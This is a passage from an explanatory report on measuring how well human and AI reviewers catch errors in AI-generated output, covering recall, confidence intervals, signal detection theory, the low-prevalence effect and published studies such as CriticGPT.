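A majority vote can discard most of the errors that reviewers flag. In the study by Sharma and colleagues, over 80% of the errors had a flag from only one of the three radiologists. Discarding them would be right if a flag from one person were usually false, but the translators in the study by Riley and colleagues kept most of a colleague's marks. Many flags that only one person raises are probably errors that the others overlooked and would accept if someone pointed them out.

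Instead of voting, a team can have a second person check the first person's flags and add more. Riley and colleagues tested whether this improves the result by comparing flags from separate groups of translators. For English to German, the F1 between two translators' first attempts was 0.32–0.35. It rose to 0.38–0.39 when the original translator had rechecked one set of flags and a colleague had checked the other.

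Another option is to keep all the flags but put the most promising ones first. Wu's program groups similar comments and ranks each group by the number of AI reviewers that contributed to it, multiplied by a measure of severity. The first ten groups contained 56% of the human concerns that the AI had found, compared with 28% when the groups were in random order.

### How uncertain is a score?

Reviewer A in the earlier example found 8 of 13 errors, a recall of 0.62. With so few errors, A's score could easily have been quite different on another batch of similar reports. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If we repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain A's long-run recall. For recall *p* on *n* errors, Wilson's formula, which works reasonably well for small numbers, gives:

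interval = (p + z² ÷ 2n ± z × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²)) ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n), where z = 1.96

A's interval runs from 0.36 to 0.82. B found 5 of the 13 errors and has an interval from 0.18 to 0.64, so the two overlap widely. A reviewer who found three of four omissions would have an interval from 0.30 to 0.95. A reviewer who found 80 of 130 errors would have a narrower one, from 0.53 to 0.69.

All these intervals assume that finding one error tells us nothing about the chance of finding the next. That is rarely true of errors in the same report, since a reviewer who is tired, or who knows the subject well, will tend to miss or find several together. The intraclass correlation measures this similarity. It is 0 if results within a report are no more alike than results from different reports, and 1 if the reviewer always finds either all of a report's errors or none. If every report has the same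 number of errors, then roughly:

effective number of errors = number of errors ÷ (1 + (errors per report − 1) × intraclass correlation)

If the 130 errors come from 13 reports with ten each, an intraclass correlation of 0.2 means they carry as much information as about 46 independent errors. At 0.5, that falls to about 24, and the interval widens to 0.42–0.78. In NOHARM, the correlation within a case was 0.5 to 0.85, partly because the test presents the same case in several slightly altered versions.

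### Resampling whole items or reviewers

A common way to allow for clustering is the cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole items. Nguyen and colleagues drew 24 papers at random from their 24, so some appeared several times and others not at all, and calculated recall on the new set. They repeated this 5,000 times and used the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Because each paper's errors stay together, the interval reflects how much recall varies from paper to paper.

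The method also works for comparing two reviewers, as long as each new sample contains the same items for both. Taking the difference within each sample removes much of the variation that comes from some papers being harder than others. The six AI models combined beat the best single model by 11.7 percentage points, with an interval from 8.1 to 15.1 points.

Resampling can't make up for having too few items. In our example of five reports, about a third of the samples leave out the first report. A's recall is then 1.00, because A found every error in the other reports. (In 1% of samples, only clean reports appear and recall is undefined.) The interval runs from 0.50 to 1.00, which looks far too favourable to A. Intervals can also be too narrow. When Nguyen and colleagues had GPT-5.5 review papers with a single prompt, its recall on reasoning errors was 60.0%, with an interval from 57.1% to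 66.7%. For surface errors, which came from many more papers, the interval was 31.5% to 60.3%. The narrower interval for reasoning errors probably means only that the few papers with those errors happened to give similar results.

We should resample reports to estimate how one reviewer would do on new reports, and resample reviewers as well to estimate how people in general would do. If nine radiologists each read thousands of reports, we would know a lot about those nine, but we would still be predicting how a tenth would do from only nine people.

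Mixed-effects models handle both sources of variation at once, and they can also adjust for the fact that some reviewers get harder items. A simple version for recall is:

log-odds of finding an error = overall average + reviewer's effect + item's effect

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of finding the error to the chance of missing it. The model treats the reviewers and items as samples from larger groups and estimates how much each group varies. It can also include terms for the type or severity of the error, or for working conditions such as help from an AI.

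Wu and colleagues used a related model for severity-weighted F1. Each of 101 physicians wrote plans for six cases, two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. The model included separate effects for physicians and cases to reduce the chance of mistaking a strong physician or an easy case for a benefit of AI. Scores were higher in both conditions that allowed AI.

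These models need some reports to be checked by more than one reviewer. If no two reviewers check the same report, the model can't distinguish a weak reviewer from a hard set of reports. Having two people check even a modest share of the reports helps.

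## Is a reviewer with higher recall more perceptive, or just quicker to flag?

Suppose reviewers G and J each check 100 flawed and 100 sound AI-written reports. G flags 80 of the flawed reports and 10 of the sound ones. J flags 90 of the flawed reports and 20 of the sound ones. J has the higher recall, but perhaps only because J flags reports on weaker evidence. Psychologists use signal detection theory to study how people tell a signal from noise, and it offers a way to tell whether J is more perceptive or just quicker to flag.

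### Sensitivity and criterion

The theory starts from two rates:

hit rate (H) = flawed items flagged ÷ all flawed items

false-alarm rate (FA) = clean items flagged ÷ all clean items

The hit rate is the same as item-level recall. The false-alarm rate is the number of false flags divided by the number of clean items, so it differs from one minus precision, which divides the false flags by the total number of flags.

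Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, describe the standard model. The reviewer forms an impression of how suspicious each item is. Flawed items look more suspicious on average, but some sound items look suspicious and some flawed ones look fine. The model assumes that these impressions are normally distributed for both flawed and sound items, with the same spread. Sensitivity (d') is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations. The criterion (c) is the level of suspicion above which the reviewer flags an item, measured from halfway between the two averages.

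d' = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(FA)]

Here z converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.10) is −1.28. G's d' is therefore 0.84 + 1.28, or 2.12, and G's c is −½ × (0.84 − 1.28), or 0.22. A d' of 0 means the reviewer can't tell flawed items from sound ones. A positive c means the reviewer is reluctant to flag, and a negative c means the reviewer flags readily. The table adds a third reviewer, K.

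| Reviewer | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 0.80 | 0.10 | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| J | 0.90 | 0.20 | 2.12 | −0.22 |
| K | 0.90 | 0.10 | 2.56 | 0.00 |

J is no more perceptive than G. Under the model, G would get exactly J's results by flagging on slightly weaker evidence. K has the same recall as J but half the false alarms, so K is more perceptive than either.

The formulas fail when a rate is 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. The log-linear correction adds 0.5 to the number of items flagged and 1 to the number of items, separately for flawed and clean items. Another correction replaces a rate of 0 with 1/(2N) and a rate of 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of items behind the rate. In the earlier example of five reports, B flagged all three flawed reports and neither clean one. B's d' is 2.12 with the first correction and 1.64 with the second, so with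 this few reports the score depends heavily on an arbitrary choice of correction. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a test of how well people work with AI, recommends estimating d' over several checking tasks because each contains few errors.

Papers also differ in what they call a hit. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts accepting correct AI advice as a hit and accepting incorrect advice as a false alarm. By that definition, G has a hit rate of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.20. G's d' is still 2.12, but c changes from 0.22 to −0.22. So a negative c can mean that people are quick to reject AI output in one paper and quick to accept it in another.

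### The case for treating oversight as signal detection

Langer and colleagues argue that this framework suits human oversight of AI, because whether someone reports an error depends on both how well they can detect errors and how much evidence they want before reporting one. Features of the task, the AI system and the person can affect either of these.

The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. A reviewer with low sensitivity may need training, more time or access to the source documents, whereas one with a badly placed criterion may only need different instructions, such as to report doubtful cases as well. A manager can't tell from recall alone which remedy to try. In the study by Beck and colleagues, for example, having to type in corrections made people reject fewer wrong figures and fewer right ones. This looks more like a higher criterion than a loss of ability.

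Langer and colleagues also apply the theory to unfair outputs, but it doesn't determine which standard of fairness is right, so someone has to choose one first. Suppose an AI shortlists job applicants. One reviewer flags any shortlist with a smaller share of women than the applicant pool, and another flags only cases where equally qualified people got different scores. If we score either reviewer by the other's standard, they will seem to have low sensitivity, even if they apply their own standard perfectly.

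### Why precision falls when errors are rare

Precision depends on prevalence, the share of items that contain an error, as well as on the reviewer:

precision = H × prevalence ÷ (H × prevalence + FA × (1 − prevalence))

The table shows what happens when G, with the same hit rate of 0.80 and false-alarm rate of 0.10, checks 1,000 reports.

| Share of reports that are flawed | Flawed reports flagged | Sound reports flagged | Precision |
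|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 50 | 89% |
| 20% | 160 | 80 | 67% |
| 5% | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 1% | 8 | 99 | 7.5% |

If a company switches to a better AI and the share of flawed reports falls from 20% to 1%, G's precision falls from 67% to 7.5% and G's F1 falls from 0.73 to 0.14. G is reviewing as well as before, but a manager might conclude that G had become careless. For the same reason, a reviewer's precision will be much higher on a test in which half of the items are flawed than in most real work.

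G could keep a precision of 67% at the lower prevalence by flagging only the most suspicious reports. But with a d' of 2.12, G would then find only about one in seven flawed reports. To keep the hit rate at 0.80 as well, G would need a d' of about 3.5.

### People miss more when targets are rare

The table assumes that G's hit rate stays the same as errors become rarer, but people's hit rates usually fall. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts the original finding by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues. In their study, people missed 7% of targets when 50% of searches contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

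People seem to miss more targets when targets are rare mainly because their criterion changes. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared how people searched when targets were rare (1% to 30% of trials) and when they were present about half the time. When targets were rare, the criterion was 1.80 standard deviations higher, while sensitivity was only 0.13 standard deviations lower, a difference that was not statistically significant. The true shift in the criterion may be smaller, because smaller studies reported larger shifts, a possible sign of publication bias. More than half of the eligible comparisons also lacked the data needed to include them.

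*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the effect as hard to reduce and cites studies that found it even in trained radiologists and airport security officers.

Feedback makes a difference, however. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, asked novices and medical professionals to identify cancerous blood cells, and reduced the share of cancerous cells from 50% to 20% during the experiment. Both groups became more reluctant to call a cell cancerous when they received feedback, the professionals less so, but neither group changed much without it. *How one block of trials influences the next* found a similar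 pattern for skin lesions in a large online sample, and people who had seen few targets with feedback remained more reluctant to flag one in the next block.

The effect might be weaker in people who review AI output, because they rarely get feedback on every item. But Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe note in their summary of earlier work that people who already know targets are rare can show the effect without feedback. A reviewer who has heard that the AI is right 99% of the time is in a similar position.

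### Stricter judgement or less looking?

A rise in c doesn't necessarily mean that the reviewer has become stricter. Caruso and colleagues describe a leading theory in which people searching for rare targets change two thresholds: they want more evidence before identifying something as a target, and they give up the search sooner. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for targets that were present in 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most misses of rare targets to lapses of attention.

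The two formulas can't fully separate these explanations. Suppose G approves 30% of the reports without reading them and judges the rest as before. G's hit rate falls from 0.80 to 0.56 and the false-alarm rate from 0.10 to 0.07. This gives a d' of 1.63 and a c of 0.66, so G seems both less perceptive and much less inclined to flag, although G's judgement of the reports they read hasn't changed. A log of which reports the reviewer opened, and for how long, would help identify the cause.

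More reviewers may not help if they share a bias. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) examined an experiment in which students classified blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the average student missed 51.1% of them. A majority vote of seven students missed even more, since a vote can't correct a mistake that most of the voters make.

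Epping and colleagues then ran an experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical images for prizes. Of the images that needed labels, 20% showed cancerous cells. The platform mixed in test images with known answers and gave feedback on those. When half of the test images showed cancerous cells, rather than 20%, people labelling the other images missed fewer cancerous cells and raised more false alarms. An organisation that plants test errors in live work could therefore change how its reviewers treat everything else.

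Some participants estimated the probability that a cell was cancerous instead of answering yes or no. The researchers adjusted these estimates with a formula fitted to the test images:

log-odds of adjusted estimate = α × log-odds of original estimate + β

They fitted α and β first for each person and then for the average of nine people. Where 20% of the test images were cancerous, the adjusted averages missed about 9% of the cancerous cells and had a false-alarm rate of about 3%. Combined yes-or-no answers missed 28%. The participants' estimates evidently held much of the information needed to find the cancerous cells, but too many of the estimates for those cells fell below the cutoff.

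All these experiments used images or simple search tasks. Reviewing AI-written text is slower, and finding an error often means comparing the text with a source. There seems to be no direct evidence on whether people show the low-prevalence effect in this work. The closest result is from *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), in which an AI reviewer checked AI-drafted briefs against company filings. When the instructions understated the drafter's error rate by a factor of ten, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It missed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when the instructions gave the true rate. The extra misses came entirely from checking less. A person could do the same, but this experiment doesn't show how often people do.

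### How AI advice can move the criterion

A recommendation from an AI can change how much evidence people require without changing their accuracy. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) tested this with 290 people in the UK. Each person saw sets of 16 words, ten with feedback and ten without, and judged whether a given theme was present in each set. One group had no help, and the others had help based on GPT-4 output that the researchers calibrated to be right 70% of the time.

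| Help from the AI | Change in c compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | −0.19 |
| Recommendation with explanation | −0.34 |
| Recommendation with tools to explore alternatives | −0.21 |
| Tools to explore the evidence, no recommendation | −0.09 (not significant) |

People who got a recommendation said that a theme was present on weaker evidence, but neither d' nor overall accuracy differed significantly between the groups. The study's baseline criterion (c) was 1.16. For someone with a d' of 1, lowering c from 1.16 to 0.82 raises the hit rate from 25% to 37% and the false-alarm rate from 5% to 9%. Participants who knew more about the task had a higher d', but their criterion was no different.

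A hit in this study meant spotting a theme, not an AI error, so the lower criterion doesn't show whether people became quicker or slower to flag the AI's mistakes. To find out, we would need their hit and false-alarm rates separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong. Twenty judgements per person may also have been too few to detect a modest difference in d'.

In the restaurant recommendation study mentioned earlier, Chen and colleagues asked a related question about AI overseers. Five language models made 4,551 usable judgements on 19 tasks, and no people acted as overseers. Each recommendation came with an account of how the assistant had supposedly reached it, and the researchers varied this account. The accounts came from templates, not from a model's actual reasoning. The shortest was a four-step summary. The detailed one went through the customer's requirements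 one by one. The longest also included a claim that the assistant had double-checked a requirement, and in flawed recommendations this was the requirement the restaurant failed to meet. This table gives the results when the customer reviews used as evidence didn't name the restaurant they described.

| Account shown | Accuracy | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.39 | 2.42 | −0.94 |
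| Short summary | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Detailed | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Detailed, with claim of double-checking | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 2.68 | −1.58 |

Accuracy fell by ten points because the models rejected more sound recommendations, not because they missed more errors. The effect came mainly from three open-weight models, while two versions of Claude Opus changed little. Naming the restaurant in each piece of evidence helped. With the longest account, it reduced the false-alarm rate of Qwen3-next-80b, the model most prone to flagging errors, from 96% to 65%. Even with the restaurant named, the three open-weight models raised more false alarms as the accounts got longer.

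The d' values are less informative than they look, because the models caught nearly every error. When the hit rate is 100%, d' depends on the correction for extreme rates, and therefore on the number of judgements. Each row pools about 285 judgements of flawed recommendations. With ten times as many and still no misses, the d' in the last row would be about 3.3 instead of 2.68. The rise in false alarms is clear, but the experiment was too easy to show whether the accounts affected the models' ability to detect errors. The evidence against each flawed recommendation was also always shown, which is often not the case when people review AI output.

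### Free flagging leaves nothing to divide by

So far, we have assumed that the reviewer gives a verdict on each item. If reviewers can flag anything in a long text, the false-alarm rate has no natural denominator, so it depends, like accuracy, on how the scorer divides the text.

In the earlier discharge letter example, the reviewer who caught 20 of the 31 incorrect sentences and wrongly flagged 20 sound ones has a d' of 2.35. If we split every sentence in two, so that each error and each flag falls in only one half, the same review has a d' of 2.63.

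One remedy is to score whole items, as we did for G and J. This gives a clear count of clean items, but the same reviewer will have a higher false-alarm rate on long items than on short ones. For example, if a reviewer wrongly flags 2.4% of sound sentences, independently from one sentence to the next, a clean letter of 20 sentences has a 39% chance of getting at least one false flag.

The other remedy is to divide the text into sentences or statements and score each one. The scorer should fix the division before the review and use it for every reviewer. The absolute value of d' is still somewhat arbitrary, but the scorer can compare reviewers who checked the same texts. To score omissions, the scorer can use a checklist of facts the text should contain.

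Peh and colleagues propose a test in which candidates check an AI draft that contains both unsupported statements and true ones. Correcting an unsupported statement is a hit, and changing a true one is a false alarm. They recommend including statements that are true but surprising, since a test that counts only hits rewards people for doubting everything. They don't yet report results from human candidates.

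### Using the reviewer's confidence

A single pair of hit and false-alarm rates describes a reviewer at only one cutoff for flagging. If reviewers also rate their confidence that each item is flawed, the scorer can calculate both rates at several cutoffs, starting with only the most confident flags and then adding less confident ones. Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. A reviewer who becomes quicker to flag moves along the same curve, while one who becomes more perceptive moves to a higher curve.

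The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that the reviewer finds a randomly chosen flawed item more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.50 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination. In the standard model, the two measures are related:

d' = √2 × z(AUC)

G's d' of 2.12 corresponds to an AUC of 0.93. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses this relationship to calculate d' from the AUC for language models that judge whether a person or an AI wrote a text. It also describes how to test the theory by telling the models that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts come from an AI. If the theory holds, this should change the criterion but not d'. The same test would work with human reviewers.

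The curve also helps to judge attempts to improve a reviewer. Fox and colleagues tried five kinds of remedy, including different instructions and several votes per note, for AI judges that overlooked omissions in clinical notes. Each remedy changed how readily the judges flagged notes, but they stayed on the same weak curve and did not become useful detectors. A remedy that only made the judges flag more notes would have looked like progress if recall were the only measure.

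### Free-response ROC analysis

Radiologists face the problem of free flagging too, because a scan has no fixed number of places where someone could wrongly mark a tumour. Free-response ROC analysis therefore replaces the false-alarm rate with the average number of false marks per scan. The reader marks any number of places and rates their confidence in each. The scorer plots the share of tumours found against the average number of false marks per scan, again starting with the most confident marks. The method still needs an answer key and a matching rule, but it doesn't need a count of correct non-flags.

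Reviewer A, for example, found 8 of 13 errors in five reports and raised four false flags. Suppose A had rated each flag as certain, probable or possible.

| Flags counted | Hits | False flags | Recall | False flags per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 4 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 |
| Certain and probable | 7 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.2 |
| All | 8 | 4 | 0.62 | 0.8 |

Reviewer B found five errors, a recall of 0.38, and raised no false flags. If we count only the flags A was certain about, A also raised no false flags but found one error fewer than B. A's higher overall recall could therefore come from a greater willingness to flag. We can't be sure, because we don't know what B would have found if B had also reported weaker suspicions.

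A common way to reduce the results to one number is to compare every error with every clean report. A comparison scores 1 if the reviewer was more confident about the error than about any false flag in the clean report, 0.5 if there is a tie, and 0 otherwise. Unflagged errors and clean reports with no flags get the lowest confidence rating. The final score is the average over all comparisons, so a reviewer who flags nothing ties every time and scores 0.50.

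Pairing each of the 13 errors with each of the two clean reports gives 26 comparisons. If A rated the false flag in report 4 as only possible, A wins 18 of them, counting ties, and scores 0.69. B also scores 0.69, whatever confidence B had in each flag. By this measure, A is quicker to flag than B but no more perceptive.

The measure counts false flags only in clean reports, so it leaves out the three that A raised in flawed ones. It is also unstable with only two clean reports. If A had rated the flag in report 4 as probable instead of possible, A's score would have been 0.62. A test that uses this measure to compare reviewers therefore needs many more clean reports.

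## What have studies found about people reviewing AI output?

People who check AI output often miss half or more of its errors, and AI checkers have usually done at least as well. It is less clear how often people wrongly flag sound work, because few experiments have measured this.

### OpenAI's CriticGPT study

In an early OpenAI study, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to critique code written by ChatGPT. They compared its critiques with those of paid contractors from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. The contractors reported a median of five years' Python experience. They could run the code and consult manuals, and they took a median of about 50 minutes per review.

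The code came in two sets. For the first, contractors planted subtle bugs in ChatGPT's answers and described each one. OpenAI asked them to check that an AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The second set contained ChatGPT answers in which a contractor had noticed a clear problem during ordinary work. These bugs were natural, but a person had already caught each one, so people probably score higher on this set than they would on natural bugs in general.

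Contractors then graded the critiques, four at a time, without knowing who or what had written them. They had a description of the known bug and answered several questions about each critique on a scale from 1 to 7. Four of the questions were proxies for recall and precision.

| Question about the critique | Stand-in for |
|---|---|
| Does it point out the known bug? | Recall |
| Does it cover all the clear and severe problems (comprehensiveness)? | Recall |
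| Does it contain at least one nitpick? | Precision |
| Does it contain at least one invented bug? | Precision |

CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught far more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. CriticGPT had an advantage because it had trained on bugs planted the same way. ChatGPT's lead over the contractors is more informative, because it had no such training and had missed many of the bugs at least once.

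McAleese and colleagues give three reasons for the contractors' low scores, in order of importance: the contractors made fewer comments, they sometimes didn't know the software library, and some of the bugs were hard. The first reason suggests that part of the gap came from a higher criterion rather than lower sensitivity. On the natural bugs, the contractors' reviews contained far fewer nitpicks and invented bugs than the models' reviews, which fits this explanation.

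Some contractors started from CriticGPT's comments, which they could keep, delete or edit, and they could also add their own. They often kept or deleted comments, but less often edited them or added new ones.

| Reviewer | Comprehensiveness | Nitpicks and invented bugs | How often graders preferred the review to an unassisted person's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | Lowest | Fewest | – |
| CriticGPT alone | Higher | Most | 62.8% |
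| Person with CriticGPT | About the same as CriticGPT alone | In between | 60.4% |

CriticGPT helped people write more complete reviews, but those reviews also contained more false claims than the ones people wrote alone. Although people removed some of CriticGPT's false claims, graders chose the joint reviews about as often as CriticGPT's own when comparing each with unassisted human reviews, so the human contribution made little difference to the overall rating.

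The stand-ins for precision record only whether a review contains at least one bad comment, so they penalize longer reviews. If one comment in five is false, a review with two comments has a 36% chance of containing a false one and a review with five has a 67% chance, although precision is 80% in both cases. Length alone could therefore explain some of the difference between people and CriticGPT. Graders also agreed less about nitpicks and comprehensiveness than about whether a critique included the known bug.

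CriticGPT also found problems that people had missed in ordinary work, mostly outside programming. McAleese and colleagues ran it on ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, contractors reviewed the answer again with the critique, and in 24% of these cases they said the problem substantially lowered the rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% received a similarly poor rating. The two figures are not directly comparable, because CriticGPT had selected the answers in the first group. Some contractors may also have believed a false criticism. According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), people sometimes labelled answers wrongly after seeing a problem the model had invented.

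### Trading missed bugs against false claims

The more claims a critique made, the more likely it was to catch the known bug and the more likely it was to include a false claim. McAleese and colleagues controlled this balance with a search method called Force Sampling Beam Search. It relies on a reward model, which is a second model trained to predict how highly contractors would rate a critique. The search has four steps:

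1. The program makes CriticGPT begin by quoting a passage of the code, and CriticGPT writes four alternative critiques from there.
2. The reward model scores the four critiques, and the program keeps the best two.
3. The program makes CriticGPT quote another passage in each of the two and continue in four different ways, then again keeps the best two of the eight results. It does this three times.
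4. The search has now produced 28 critiques of different lengths (4 + 8 + 8 + 8). The program chooses the one with the highest total:

total = reward model's score + length modifier × number of quoted passages

Suppose a critique with two quoted passages has a score of 1.0 and one with five has a score of 0.4. With a length modifier of 0.1 per passage, the totals are 1.2 and 0.9, so the program chooses the shorter critique. With a modifier of 0.3, the totals are 1.6 and 1.9, so it chooses the longer one. Changing the modifier therefore shifts the balance between shorter and longer critiques without retraining CriticGPT.

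McAleese and colleagues tried four values of the modifier, which produced critiques averaging two, three, four and five quoted passages. They plotted comprehensiveness against the rate of nitpicks and invented bugs for each value. The resulting curve is a precision-recall frontier, on which CriticGPT can become more comprehensive only by making more false claims.

Contractors working with CriticGPT did better than this frontier, writing more comprehensive reviews than CriticGPT could alone at the same rate of false claims. This is stronger evidence of a human contribution than the overall ratings are, because if the contractors had only become more or less willing to flag problems, their reviews would have moved along the frontier. The contractors evidently had some ability to tell CriticGPT's good comments from its bad ones.

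The frontier doesn't show which point on it is best. OpenAI wanted the critiques to help people produce better training data, and McAleese and colleagues write that they "do not currently know what balance is optimal" for that purpose. Finding out would have required collecting a separate set of training data at each point and comparing the models trained on each set, which was too expensive.

Nor did critiques always help people reach the right verdict. In another experiment, contractors saw two solutions to a difficult programming problem, one that passed its tests and one that failed, together with an AI critique of each. They had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution and could not run the code. The critiques made no significant difference, apparently because the critic couldn't find the bugs either. (It was an early version without the search method.)

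The models in this study are well out of date, so it is a poor guide to how people compare with current AI. Its results for people working alone are probably less outdated.

### How many errors do people catch?

Fox and colleagues report that in the simulation described earlier, physicians reviewing AI-drafted replies to patients found about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. AI found a similar share on a different task, detecting omissions in clinical notes. The two best methods that Fox and colleagues tested found 24.6% and 36.9% of the omissions, and raised false alarms on 2.7% and 6.2% of the notes with nothing removed.

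Fox and colleagues cite no false-alarm rate for the physicians, so we can't conclude that the physicians and the AI did equally well. Someone who flagged a third of the messages at random would also catch about a third of the flawed ones.

Recall alone does show how many errors got through. In the simulation, at least two-thirds of them did, whatever the false-alarm rate was.

Programmers did somewhat better in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, exposing 49% of the planted defects in AI-written code. That figure also doesn't show how often they suspected defects in correct code.

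Individual results can vary widely. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which twelve radiologists looked for words missing from texts. On average they found 61.8% of the missing words, but individual radiologists ranged from 42% to 92%. The task was easier than finding a fact missing from a clinical note, because the surrounding text showed where the gaps were.

Similar tests of lawyers are hard to find, although people clearly miss errors in AI-written legal documents. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) found more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations. They also tested AI models, but not lawyers, on 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs in which they had planted errors. GPT-5, which could take several steps to verify each excerpt, had a recall of 84.4% and an F1 of 55.0%. If both figures come from the same pooled counts, its precision was about 41%,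 so a lawyer who relied on it would have to check about three false flags for every two correct ones.

*RadMatch* (2026) includes one of the few counts of people's false flags. Four radiologists looked for errors in radiology reports, with two reading each report. They didn't know how many errors the researchers had planted.

| Planted errors in the report | Average number of errors logged per reading |
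|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 |
| 1–2 | 1.3 |
| 3–4 | 2.7 |
| 5–7 | 4.2 |

In 32 readings of reports with no planted errors, the radiologists logged three errors, none clinically significant. They raised a false alarm in at most 9% of these readings. The other rows don't give recall, because some of the logged errors may not be planted ones, but they do set an upper limit on it. Reports in the last row had at least five planted errors each, so the radiologists found at most 84% of them (4.2 ÷ 5), assuming that each logged error matches at most one planted error.

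These radiologists knew their task was to look for errors. In daily work, where most reports have no errors, the low-prevalence effect might reduce both their false alarms and their hits.

### People alone, AI alone or both?

*CARE* compares people and AI on both recall and precision. Three clinicians, all co-authors of the paper, each reviewed 25 AI-written summaries of consultations or hospital records. They highlighted important sentences in the source text that the summary had left out, and edited the summary. In about half of the reviews, chosen at random, they could see an AI's flags. The answer key was a set of omissions that GPT-5 had identified.

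| Source of the flags | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians without AI | 50.4% | 15.2% |
| AI alone | 56.7% | 17.7% |
| Clinicians' own highlights when they saw the AI's flags | 60.3% | 15.2% |
| Those highlights and the AI's flags combined | 79.0% | Not reported |

When the clinicians saw the AI's flags, their own highlights had about ten points higher recall and the same precision. With so few reviews, the increase could be due to chance (*p* = 0.08). Recall also varied widely between clinicians, which the average doesn't show. Without AI, two of them found 70% and 63% of the omissions, while the third found only 20%.

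The combined recall of 79.0% is harder to interpret because it counts an omission as found if the AI flagged it, even when the clinician ignored the flag. The clinicians highlighted only about half of the sentences the AI had flagged. In a GPT-5 check of 70 edited summaries, editing had reduced the omission rate by about 12 percentage points, with or without AI help. The large gain in combined recall therefore didn't produce noticeably more complete summaries.

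The low precision may be due more to the answer key than to mistakes by the clinicians. They highlighted about 33 sentences per review, of which only about five were omissions according to the key. But GPT-5 had judged importance by a single human-written summary, and the clinicians may reasonably have wanted to include other things. The comparison may also favour the AI, because the model that produced the flags belongs to the same family as GPT-5 and could make similar judgements.

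The AI's flags had almost no effect on review time, which averaged 11.3 minutes with them and 11.4 without. But combining the highlights and the flags gives roughly 46 sentences per review, and someone would have to consider the extra ones to benefit from the higher recall.

Another way to combine people and AI is to divide the work between them. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini model. For each sentence, they had a trusted verdict on whether it was accurate. They recruited 475 people online to check the sentences and built an AI fact-checker that could search the web.

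Researchers ran an AI fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and took its most common verdict. They measured confidence as the share of valid runs that gave that verdict. If the share was 62% or less, they replaced the AI's verdict with the majority verdict of the people who had checked the sentence.

| Who gave the verdict | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| Majority of several people | 80.6% |
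| AI | 87.7% |
| AI, with people deciding when it was unsure | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing evidence that the AI had found | 91.3% |

People were less accurate than the AI overall, but more accurate on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was low (71.3% against 60.5%). That difference is about 30 sentences, which accounts for the whole increase in accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. A person who is less accurate than the AI on average can therefore improve the result, if the AI's confidence is a good guide to where it is likely to be wrong.

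These figures are for accuracy, so we can't tell from them whether the combined method caught more inaccurate sentences or rejected fewer accurate ones. Jain and colleagues counted a sentence as "inaccurate" when people's votes tied, which tends to raise both recall and the false-alarm rate.

### Do reviewers find more errors or just follow the AI?

AI flags can lead reviewers to look in the right places, but they can also lead them to change things they would otherwise have left alone. *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 24 professional translators, who corrected Italian or Dutch machine translations of English medical abstracts and social media posts. The researchers planted 13 serious errors in the translations, for example by negating a statement or changing a number.

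In one study, some translators saw highlights on suspicious words and others saw none. The highlights came from one of two automatic methods or from words that other translators had changed. Translators with highlights corrected 16% to 20% more of the planted errors. This is a rough estimate, because only three translators per language worked without highlights. It also covers only recall, not how often translators changed text that was already right.

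The total amount of editing changed as well, in opposite directions for the two languages.

| Language | Share of text edited without highlights | Share of text edited with highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Italian | 5% | 12%–16% |
| Dutch | 14% | 9%–11% |

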